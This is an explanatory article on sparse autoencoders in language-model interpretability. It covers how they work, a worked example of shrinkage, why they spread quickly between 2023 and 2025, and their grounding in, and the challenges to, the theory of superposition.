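# Why Sparse Autoencoders Spread So Quickly in Interpretability Research

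## What a sparse autoencoder is and the problem it was meant to solve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a short list of active units drawn from a pool of many thousands. Researchers hope that each unit stands for something a person could name, such as text in Arabic script or a court citation. Between late 2023 and early 2025, the method went from a few papers to the default tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. It is no longer the default, and researchers still argue about why it caught on so quickly and whether the evidence justified its adoption.

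Developers design the procedure used to train a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure determines how the model learns but not what it learns. Testing shows developers the model's outputs, while mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the computation that produces them in steps that a person can follow and check. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes this approach as breaking a network into components that are easier to understand than the whole. The first task is therefore to find the right components.

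### Activations and the trouble with neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, one of the small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an activation has 512 entries. Each activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of the entries, such as 0.6 of entry 12 plus 0.8 of entry 300.

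In some parts of a layer, each entry is the output of one neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs from earlier in the network. The obvious approach was therefore to study the network one neuron at a time, finding out what makes each neuron fire and then using the connecting weights to see how earlier neurons combine into later ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried this on InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and in places it worked very well. They found neurons that detect curves at particular angles, and traced how the network combines wheel and window detectors into a car detector.

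Other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to excite it contain recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not detecting some subtle visual property that cats and cars share. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

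Researchers could work with a neuron that needs four labels, but neurons with several meanings cause a worse problem by making the connections between them hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider those one at a time. Researchers can then no longer read an algorithm off the weights.

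The favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. If something like that is true, single neurons are the wrong directions to examine, and a better set may exist. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on a model with one layer of 512 neurons and found a direction that is active mostly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the direction is active. The direction draws on many neurons, 27 of them with a coefficient of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so anyone examining the 512 neurons one by one would have missed the Arabic direction.

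### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x, which has n entries, into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, then tries to rebuild x from that list. The numbers in the list are the values of the units in the autoencoder's hidden layer, called latents. Researchers choose the number of latents, m, which is normally well above n. Bricken and colleagues, with n = 512, trained versions with 512 to 131,072 latents.

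The encoder computes the latents' values:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here b is a learned list of n numbers that the encoder subtracts from every activation x. E is a weight matrix with one row for each latent, and multiplying E by x − b gives a score for how well x − b lines up with each row. The list c holds one learned number per latent, which acts as a threshold when it is negative. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result f is a list of m numbers, f₁ to fₘ, and a latent is active when its number is above zero.

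The decoder turns that list back into an activation:

x̂ = Df + b

The matrix D has one column of n numbers for each latent. Column i, written dᵢ, is the direction for latent i, so the reconstruction x̂ is b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is the offset. The columns together are called the dictionary. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues):

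L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latents' values (their L1 norm) multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher sets. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The language model does not change while the autoencoder is trained, and the formula uses no labels or human judgements.

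Without the sparsity penalty, an autoencoder with twice as many latents as neurons could copy every activation perfectly by assigning two latents to each neuron, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. A researcher would learn no more from these latents than from the neurons themselves. The penalty pushes the network to reconstruct each activation with little total latent activity.

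The number of active latents, called L0, measures sparsity more directly than the sum of their values, but gradient-based training can't minimize it directly because it isn't differentiable. Researchers therefore train on the sum and report L0 afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports L0 for a range of sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The largest had 98,304 latents, of which about 44 were active on an average token.

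The standard recipe fixes every column of D at length 1 so that the network cannot lower the penalty just by rescaling. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain that a network could otherwise make its columns ten times longer and its latent values ten times smaller, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty by 90%.

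### A worked example in two dimensions

Take activations with only two entries, and a dictionary of three directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Without the offset b, twice d₁ exactly reproduces the activation x = (2, 0). But the three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount of all three doesn't change the reconstruction. The coefficients (3, 1, 1) therefore work just as well, as do (2 + t, t, t) for any positive t. These all have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is smallest when t is zero and only d₁ is active, because the coefficients sum to 2 + 3t.

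The penalty also does something less welcome. With λ = 0.2, the exact answer is not the one with the lowest loss:

| Coefficients | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| (1.9, 0, 0) | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| (1.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

With only d₁ active, the loss is (2 − f₁)² + 0.2f₁. Its slope, −2(2 − f₁) + 0.2, is zero at f₁ = 1.9. Raising f₂ or f₃ from there increases the loss. An encoder can produce this solution in one step if its rows equal the three directions and each entry of c is −0.1. The dot products of the rows with the activation are 2, −1 and −1. Adding c gives 1.9, −1.1 and −1.1, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero.

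The missing 0.1 does not depend on the activation's size. The blog post *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* shows that a true strength g comes out as g − λ/2, so strong signals lose proportionally little and anything weaker than λ/2 disappears. The post also reports that in sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the length of the original activations at every layer but the last. Researchers call this effect shrinkage or feature suppression, and they designed several later architectures largely to get rid of it.

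The example starts with the three directions already known, whereas real training has to find the dictionary as well as the coefficients. It also assumes that the sparsest explanation is the true one. If a model had actually combined the three directions with strengths 3, 1 and 1, its activation would still be (2, 0), and the sparse autoencoder would still return (1.9, 0, 0).

### Latents and features

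That last possibility is why features need to be distinguished from latents. A feature is a concept or property that the language model itself represents, usually assumed to be represented as a direction in activation space. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, with its encoder row and its decoder column. The model's features do not depend on the sparse autoencoder, whereas training with a different m or λ can produce different latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining a feature as a ground-truth concept the model operates on and a latent as a learned direction that may encode one.

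Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sparse combination of unknown "network features", and they aim to learn a dictionary that contains a close match for each feature. But the loss never compares the dictionary with the network's features, because nobody has a list of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering the underlying structure is a separate matter. Researchers can check recovery on synthetic data, where they chose the true directions themselves, but with a real language model they have to argue that it happened.

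Leask and colleagues illustrate how a latent can be interpretable without being one of the network's features. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes as six separate features. A sparse autoencoder with six latents could learn exactly those, and a blue square would then activate two of them. One with nine latents could learn a latent for every combination, and a blue square would activate only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1, the activations of the two separate latents sum to 2, while a single "blue square" latent pointing between them has an activation of √2, about 1.41. The loss penalises the sum of activations, so it favours the combined latent, even though the network handles colour and shape separately. Anyone who looked at the inputs that activate the combined latent would label it correctly, but it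 is not one of the network's features. Leask and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, where a latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Papers use these words inconsistently, which causes a fair amount of confusion. Bricken and colleagues call the learned directions features, but explicitly take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use "feature" only for what the sparse autoencoder learned, which is not necessarily interpretable. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders for discovery, uses "feature" for any number that helps represent an input and "concept" for the human idea. So when a paper reports that a sparse autoencoder found 4,096 features, it may be reporting only the number of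 latents, m, that its authors picked. It may also be claiming that the language model represents 4,096 separate things, which would be a remarkable finding. It is safest to read "feature" as "latent" unless the authors argue for more.

### Linear probes and steering

Researchers already had simpler ways to work with directions in activation space. For example, they can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a frozen model's activations at one layer. The probe uses labelled examples to find the direction that best separates text containing a known concept from text without it. Researchers can then use the probe's output on new text to measure how strongly that layer represents the concept, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) does.

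Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, as it runs, without changing its parameters. A common way to get the direction, described in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), is to take the average activation on one group of examples and subtract the average on a contrasting group.

A sparse autoencoder can stand in for either a probe or a steering vector. The value of a single latent can act as a detector for a concept, and its decoder column is a direction that a researcher can add to or remove from the model's activations. Probing and steering by the subtraction method both require someone to pick the concept and collect labelled examples of it first, while training a sparse autoencoder requires only a large set of activations.

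## How fast the method spread, and the earlier versions that did not

By 2021, researchers had broken language-model activations into sparse combinations of directions without using labels, but very few others took up the idea. In 2023, a closely related method, the sparse autoencoder, spread through interpretability research within months. An explanation of that spread also has to account for why the earlier method did not catch on.

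### What "adoption" means

Adoption of sparse autoencoders can mean attention, use as the default tool, or belief that their latents are the model's own features. Attention is the easiest to measure, because papers, forum posts and demonstrations can be counted, but a critical paper adds as much to the count as an enthusiastic one. Use as the default tool means that researchers who want to look inside a model try a sparse autoencoder first, often without comparing it with anything else. A researcher can train sparse autoencoders every day without believing that the latents are the model's own features, so evidence for one kind of adoption is weak evidence for another.

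### The record from 2022 to 2025

The first public report came in December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Researchers at Conjecture, an AI company, were responding to recent work at Anthropic on superposition. They built artificial activations from known directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and trained a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty on these activations. To their slight surprise, the decoder columns came out close to the true directions. The results from a small six-layer language model looked different enough from the artificial case that they could not tell whether the method had worked there. They published early so that others could build on the work.

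By June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* had reproduced the artificial-data result and shared its code, because Conjecture's own code was proprietary. It also mentions replications by Adam Shai and by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

The two papers that made the method known came out on 21 September and 5 October 2023. The first was by Cunningham and colleagues, who also presented it as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The second was Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, with Bricken as first author. The teams reached similar results on different models, which made the method look more solid. But they had some familiarity with each other's work. Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the Conjecture report, supervised Cunningham's project, and the Conjecture researchers had thanked Bricken for comments on their report.

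Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, posted an open-source replication of the Anthropic paper 18 days after it came out. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom made sparse autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 Small freely available. By April, one of the two main goals of Nanda's team was to scale the method to larger models.

Large companies then applied the method to large models. In May 2024, Anthropic published results on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and briefly offered the public a version steered to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. OpenAI researchers posted a scaling paper on 6 June. On 19 July, DeepMind gave researchers early access to sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, Google's open model, and a larger release called Gemma Scope followed.

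The retreat started on 26 March 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind announced in a post that they were deprioritizing fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, partly because linear probes had outperformed the autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. Nanda, a co-author, later said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had written the post "slightly provocatively" to help move the field, and that people misread it as a claim that the method does not work. He now calls it a fairly useful tool that had received too much of the field's effort. Researchers retreated from treating the method as the default, but they kept publishing on it. In 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, still described "much excitement" about the method alongside a growing number of negative results.

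### Counting the spread

There are two usable counts, and neither is good. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page collects posts on the subject from an online forum where much AI safety research first appears. Its 117 posts run from the Conjecture report to 14 November 2024:

| Period | Posts | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2022 to 20 September 2023 | 7 | 0.8 |
| 21 September to 31 December 2023 | 13 | 3.9 |
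| 1 January to 22 May 2024 | 30 | 6.4 |
| 23 May to 14 November 2024 | 67 | 11.6 |

The rate rose at every step. But users tag posts by hand, and they have missed some and included at least one odd one, about whether language models are conscious. The list also stops before the retreat, covers a single community, and gives no total for interpretability posts for comparison. It can show that attention was growing on this forum, but not the method's share of the field's work.

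Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies, dating one to 2023, 18 to 2024, 53 to 2025 and 66 to 2026, with a cutoff of 12 October 2026. They warn against reading these numbers as a growth curve. Each study is dated by the version they cite, so a 2024 preprint that a conference published in 2025 counts as 2025. They also searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards and selected it for relevance. Because of the lag in dates, the survey can't date the boom or the retreat to within a few months. But it includes many preprints that first appeared in 2026, which makes it hard to argue that researchers abandoned the method after March 2025.

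Neither count measures whether researchers used sparse autoencoders by default. The best evidence for that is testimony from people with a stake in the method. Christopher Potts of Stanford works on competing causal methods and helped build a steering benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did badly. He says interpretability was identified with sparse autoencoders for about ten months, from 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. He remembers junior researchers who could not imagine another approach, and he objected publicly in August 2024 that the field had converged too early. Nanda, whose team had invested heavily in the method, told 80,000 Hours that it became "a bit of a craze in the field for most of 2024". Because one is a critic and the other a leading user, their agreement on roughly when it happened is more convincing than either account alone. Potts's exact start date, which marks the Golden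 Gate demonstration, is more doubtful, because 50 of the 117 forum posts are older than that and the monthly rate of posts had already risen about eightfold.

The record is weakest on whether researchers believed that latents were the model's features, and people publicly doubted this throughout the boom. A LessWrong post in February 2024 asked whether sparse autoencoders find "true features". In August 2024, Lewis Smith, later the first-named author of DeepMind's March 2025 post, argued that the strong version of the feature hypothesis could be wrong, and his post has the second-highest score on the list. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* described the method as "a popular tool" while reporting results that made its output harder to trust. Many of the people who made the method popular seem to have held the belief loosely, or not at all,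 so the main things to explain are why the method got so much attention and why people used it by default.

### The same idea in 2017 and 2021

Sparse coding, which describes data as a combination of a few elements from a learned dictionary, is much older than language models. The Conjecture researchers cite a 1996 paper on it by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Others applied the idea to language long before 2023.

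In *SPINE* (2017), Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. The vectors were static, so a word had the same vector in every sentence. They trained it on 15,000 common words, expanding each word's 300 numbers into 1,000 hidden units. They tried the L1 penalty that later became standard, but preferred a different pair of penalties that gave more coherent units for the same reconstruction error.

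To test whether the units meant anything, the team showed crowdworkers the four words that most activated a unit, plus one intruder, and asked them to pick the intruder. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The workers' majority answer was right for 26% of the dimensions in the original word2vec vectors, one of the two sets the team used, and for 75% of the autoencoder's units. The team also released its code and compared the new vectors with the originals on seven language tasks. The new vectors did better on six tasks for one set and on three for the other. The method stayed in a small specialist literature, with follow-ups such as *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020).

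*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) came much closer to the later work. Yun and Chen's co-authors included Olshausen and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. They decomposed activations from every layer of BERT, a Google language model, into a "sparse linear superposition" of learned directions, and they minimised essentially the same loss that sparse autoencoders later used.

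Unlike sparse autoencoders, their method had no encoder, so they found the coefficients by running an iterative algorithm on each activation for up to 1,000 steps. Training took about two days on a single consumer graphics card and used at most 40 million activations (200,000 steps of 200 each), compared with the 8 billion that Bricken and colleagues used.

They also argued, as people later did for sparse autoencoders, that probes can only confirm structure researchers already have in mind. Some of the directions they found were unexpected, such as one for measurements followed by a conversion in brackets. Another direction responded to "left" as a verb. A classifier that used only this direction's value identified the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to tag parts of speech. They chose that word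 themselves, so the result shows that the method can find a clean direction but not how often it does. They also put up a website where readers could browse the texts that most activated each direction.

Nanda called the paper "lovely" on 80,000 Hours. He said that Facebook's lab did not continue the work and that he didn't know why.

| | Subramanian and colleagues | Yun and colleagues | The two 2023 papers |
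|---|---|---|---|
| Material decomposed | Static word vectors | Activations from every layer of BERT | Activations from small next-word predictors |
| Source of the coefficients | Trained encoder | Iterative algorithm | Trained encoder |
| Labels needed to train | None | None | None |
| Check on meaning | Crowdworkers spot an intruder | Reading top texts, hand-written test sentences | Reading top texts, scores produced with a language model |
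| Edits to activations to see the effect on output | No | No | Yes |
| Public material | Code and vectors | Browsable website | Code, browsable website |

Much of the 2023 approach was therefore old. The new parts included editing activations to test whether a latent affected the model's behaviour, and language models good enough to write and score descriptions of latents. The stated purpose had also changed. Yun and colleagues offered a visualisation tool, and Subramanian and colleagues wanted more readable word vectors, while the 2023 teams wanted components they could use to reverse-engineer a model. The 2023 teams also had an audience, because mechanistic interpretability researchers had found neurons disappointing and Anthropic had recently published its work on superposition.

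### Preconditions and triggers

A precondition is something the method needed in order to spread, but that could be in place for years without causing the spread. A trigger is a change that came shortly before the spread and set it off once the preconditions were in place. Anything that was just as true in 2017 or 2021 can be at most a precondition. The method needed no labels in 2017, and by 2021 someone with one consumer graphics card could apply it to a real language model and publish a website of readable examples. The method might never have spread without these advantages, but they can't explain why it spread when it did.

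The nine months after the Conjecture report give a closer comparison because less changed. The theory of superposition, the L1-penalised autoencoder and the forum audience were all present in December 2022, but only six more posts appeared on the LessWrong list before 21 September 2023. The report had no convincing result on a language model, no public code and no large laboratory behind it. The method had all three by the end of October 2023. The theory therefore looks like a precondition, and the results, the tools and Anthropic's name seem more likely to explain the rapid spread, though they arrived too close together to separate their effects by date.

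The comparison with the precursors is limited because many things changed between 2021 and 2023, including the arrival of ChatGPT and the public interest in language models that came with it. Two failures and one success can show that a factor was not enough to make the method spread, but they can't show which of the new factors caused the success. The same factor can also be stronger in one case than in another. A website about BERT had less to offer than a browser for a commercial chatbot's latents, so a cause that was too weak in 2021 could have been strong enough in 2024.

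The timing also suggests that the method's spread had more than one cause. Attention first rose sharply in the autumn of 2023, after two papers on very small models. If Potts is roughly right, the method became the default about eight months later, after Anthropic had applied it to a model that people used.

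## The fit with the theory of superposition

Both Conjecture and Cunningham et al. gave superposition as their reason for trying sparse autoencoders on language models. The method looked like the obvious next step to anyone who accepted the theory.

### The argument

According to the theory of superposition, a language model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and it represents far more concepts than that space has dimensions. Any given concept is also absent from almost all text. If all of this is true, a method that searches for a large set of directions, only a few of them active at once, should find the concepts.

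Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made the fullest case for the premises in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They supported the idea that networks store concepts as directions with an old result about word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". They also argued that because layers mostly multiply and add, a neuron can pick out a concept in one step if the previous layer stored it as a direction, and otherwise needs more steps.

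In theory, a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, an active concept makes some others look slightly active too. This interference stays low when each concept is rarely active. For example, few tokens have anything to do with Martin Luther King, so his direction seldom interferes with others.

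The conclusion draws on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one when most of the long list is zero. If at most k of the n numbers in the long list are non-zero, the shorter list needs roughly k log(n/k) entries, times a constant. For a million concepts with 50 active at a time, k log(n/k) is about 495, so an activation with a few thousand entries could in principle represent a million concepts, provided that nearly all of them are off at any one time.

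### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues then built a small network in which they could watch superposition happen. Its input x is a made-up list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h represents an activation, and column i of W is the direction for feature i. Training minimises the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by feature importance Iᵢ.

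When the network has two dimensions for five features of differing importance, the number it stores depends on their sparsity. If the features are always active, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU stores only as many features as it has dimensions, at any sparsity.

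The smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, shows why. The network can keep one feature and guess the average for the other, which is W = (1, 0). Or it can store both in opposite directions, W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only one feature is active, the second scheme restores both perfectly, because ReLU turns the unwanted negative value into zero. It fails only when both are active and partly cancel. Write p = 1 − S for the chance that a feature is active. The average loss is then p/3 − p²/4 for the first scheme and p²/3 for the second, with b set to zero in the second:

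| Chance that a feature is active | Loss, one feature kept | Loss, both in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Superposition is the best scheme once p falls below 4/7. Elhage and colleagues mapped the best solution across sparsity and importance and found that it switches abruptly between the schemes. They also trained networks with only 40 neurons to compute the absolute value of 100 sparse features. The networks did this approximately, using neurons that each served several features, so superposition could be a way to compute with features as well as store them.

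The experiment showed that networks learned superposition when the researchers gave them sparse features of unequal importance and too few dimensions to represent each feature separately. It did not show whether language models face similar conditions, and the paper says it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. The paper's evidence from real networks was that they are consistent with the toy model's predictions. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which presumably detect rarer things.

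### Three ways out, and why one was left

Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition: training models that don't have it, working out the directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combining the two by changing the model enough to make the later analysis easier. They described the second as a fairly standard sparse coding problem on an enormous scale, with a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens and perhaps a thousand times more directions than neurons.

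*Toy Models of Superposition* also argued that a complete list of a model's features would be a big step towards showing that certain harmful mechanisms do not exist in it, which no amount of testing outputs can do. This made sparse coding far more attractive to people worried about AI safety than it had been as a new way of visualising BERT.

Anthropic first spent a good deal of time on models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report training models with very sparse activations, in the extreme case with a single active neuron, and finding that the neurons still had several meanings. To explain why, they consider one neuron that either fires or doesn't, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82.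 If it fires for two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

That left analysis after training, and the same paper gives two reasons for using a sparse autoencoder instead of a stronger existing algorithm. A sparse autoencoder can handle billions of activations. The team also worried that an iterative algorithm, like the one Yun and colleagues had run on BERT, might be "too strong" and recover information that the model itself cannot access. An autoencoder's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, so the model can probably access whatever the encoder can. This is a thoughtful argument for a weaker method, though that method was also the more convenient one.

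### Concepts that are not single directions

The premise that concepts are directions is only partly true. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps later. The researchers found the circles using sparse autoencoders, so the method can give clues to structure that its assumptions leave out.

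On its own, though, a sparse autoencoder tends to break a circle up. It can minimize the number of active latents by giving each day its own latent. Every label would be correct, but readers would miss the order of the days, which the model uses, unless they also compared the angles between the decoder columns. If a concept fills the whole circle and only one latent may be active, k evenly spaced directions leave a worst-case error of sin(π/k) times the radius. That is 0.43 for 7 latents, 0.22 for 14 and 0.11 for 28, so halving the error takes about twice as many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that when the model's features have more than one dimension, giving each latent one direction causes feature splitting, the tendency of larger dictionaries to replace one latent with several narrower ones.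 Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study the general case, in which a concept occupies a curved surface.

The strength of an activation can also carry meaning. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a neuron that fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", so one direction stood for two unrelated things. The model predicted words like "was" after a weak firing and "acy" after a strong one. It was a one-layer network that the team had forced to have sparse activations, so the example shows that such codes are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

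These objections don't refute the argument, because many concepts do seem to behave like directions, and a method that finds those is worth having. But they do weaken the hope of a complete list of concepts, which was the main goal.

### How many concepts there are

Nobody has counted a language model's concepts. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that language models contain information about people with modest public profiles, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million. They argued informally that there must be an enormous number of facts that rare. But a model can contain information about a person without having a separate direction for that person. It might combine a few general directions instead.

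Neurons with several meanings can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the easiest to picture, two concepts in two dimensions are stored in perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions don't overlap, so a rotation separates them. The other two are non-linear codes and representations that combine information without having features. Bricken and colleagues' neuron with two contexts is another example of several meanings without superposition.

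Reconstruction error might have shown how many features a model has. If the number is definite, the error should fall quickly as the dictionary grows, then level off once every feature has its latent. Anthropic looked for this leveling off in small networks trained to read handwritten digits and didn't find it. The directions were interpretable, often one for each way of drawing a digit, but to get a low error the team needed either about as many directions as there were images or many active directions per image. They could not rule out that the directions were just clusters of similar images. In January 2024, four months before the company's best-known results, they wrote that their newer work also produced interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the "true features".

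### More than one solution

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known and only their strengths must be found. Researchers studying a language model must infer both from its activations. Many combinations of directions and strengths fit the activations about equally well, and the sparsest may not be the true one. For example, no method can separate two concepts that always appear together.

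Researchers had nonetheless suggested that sparse autoencoders might find one correct and complete set of units. To test this, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one dictionary into another and found that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the latents' directions, which is how they had split the Einstein latent into parts. Dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points also differ, which makes the idea of one correct set even harder to defend.

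Proofs that recovery works came late. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which a sparse description is unique and a single-layer autoencoder can find it. Chen et al. (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, present what they call the first training algorithm for sparse autoencoders with a recovery guarantee, which holds for data drawn from their own statistical model. Cui et al. (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a reweighted loss to improve recovery in general cases. When the method spread in 2023 and 2024, its users had successes on artificial data and an analogy with compressed sensing, which were decent reasons to try it but not to assume it had worked on a real model.

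### Sparsity in place of interpretability

Researchers wanted directions that a person can understand, but no formula defines that. Sparsity can be written as a formula that a computer can optimise, so the field searched for sparse directions and hoped they would be interpretable. Nanda described this move on the 80,000 Hours podcast and called it a "weird logical leap". A model has information about the podcast, for example, but almost never uses it, so a direction for the podcast should matter a great deal on a little text and not at all on the rest. An arbitrary direction, which mixes many concepts weakly, doesn't behave like that.

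Nanda's argument says that concepts are sparse. The method needs the reverse, that sparse directions are concepts, and that doesn't follow. Anthropic's digit templates were sparse and may have been no more than clusters. Nanda's own counterexample is a model that represents both "starts with E" and "elephant". Since the second implies the first, an autoencoder can save an active latent by learning "starts with E, except for elephant", which is sparser than the real concept and not one that anybody would choose. (Researchers call this feature absorption.)

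The leap still worked more often than it might have, and many of the directions turned out to be readable. It also turned the vague goal of finding a model's concepts into a loss that engineers could minimise. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would measure how good a dictionary was. They tried several, including the total information needed to describe the activations, and found none satisfactory. They relied instead on reading latents by hand, on how often latents fired, on the reconstruction error and on toy models with known answers. So researchers could optimise the loss precisely, but they judged partly by eye whether they had found the model's concepts.

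### The 2026 dispute over neurons

All of this starts from the observation that neurons are hard to interpret. Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that made this observation famous, but in 2026 he took it back. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the classic evidence and that most neurons can be understood directly.

The original example of superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. According to Cammarata, no later neuron does retrieve it, and nobody has published a second circuit of the same shape. Cammarata also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons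 had been easy to interpret before, and 99–100% were afterwards. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, a change that added no neurons should not have fixed the problem. This result is a problem for Elhage and colleagues, who had treated the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's later layers as evidence for their theory.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from an audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. The audit treats the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range as separate poles. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are very different from Anthropic's 2023 ratings, in which the median neuron scored zero.

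Part of the gap comes from how one counts a neuron's jobs. Cammarata attributes most leftover mixtures to neurons growing offshoots, as in a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". An auditor who sees only the texts might record two jobs where one who knows the neuron's history would record one. Cammarata says the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing, and asks readers to take them as a rough guide.

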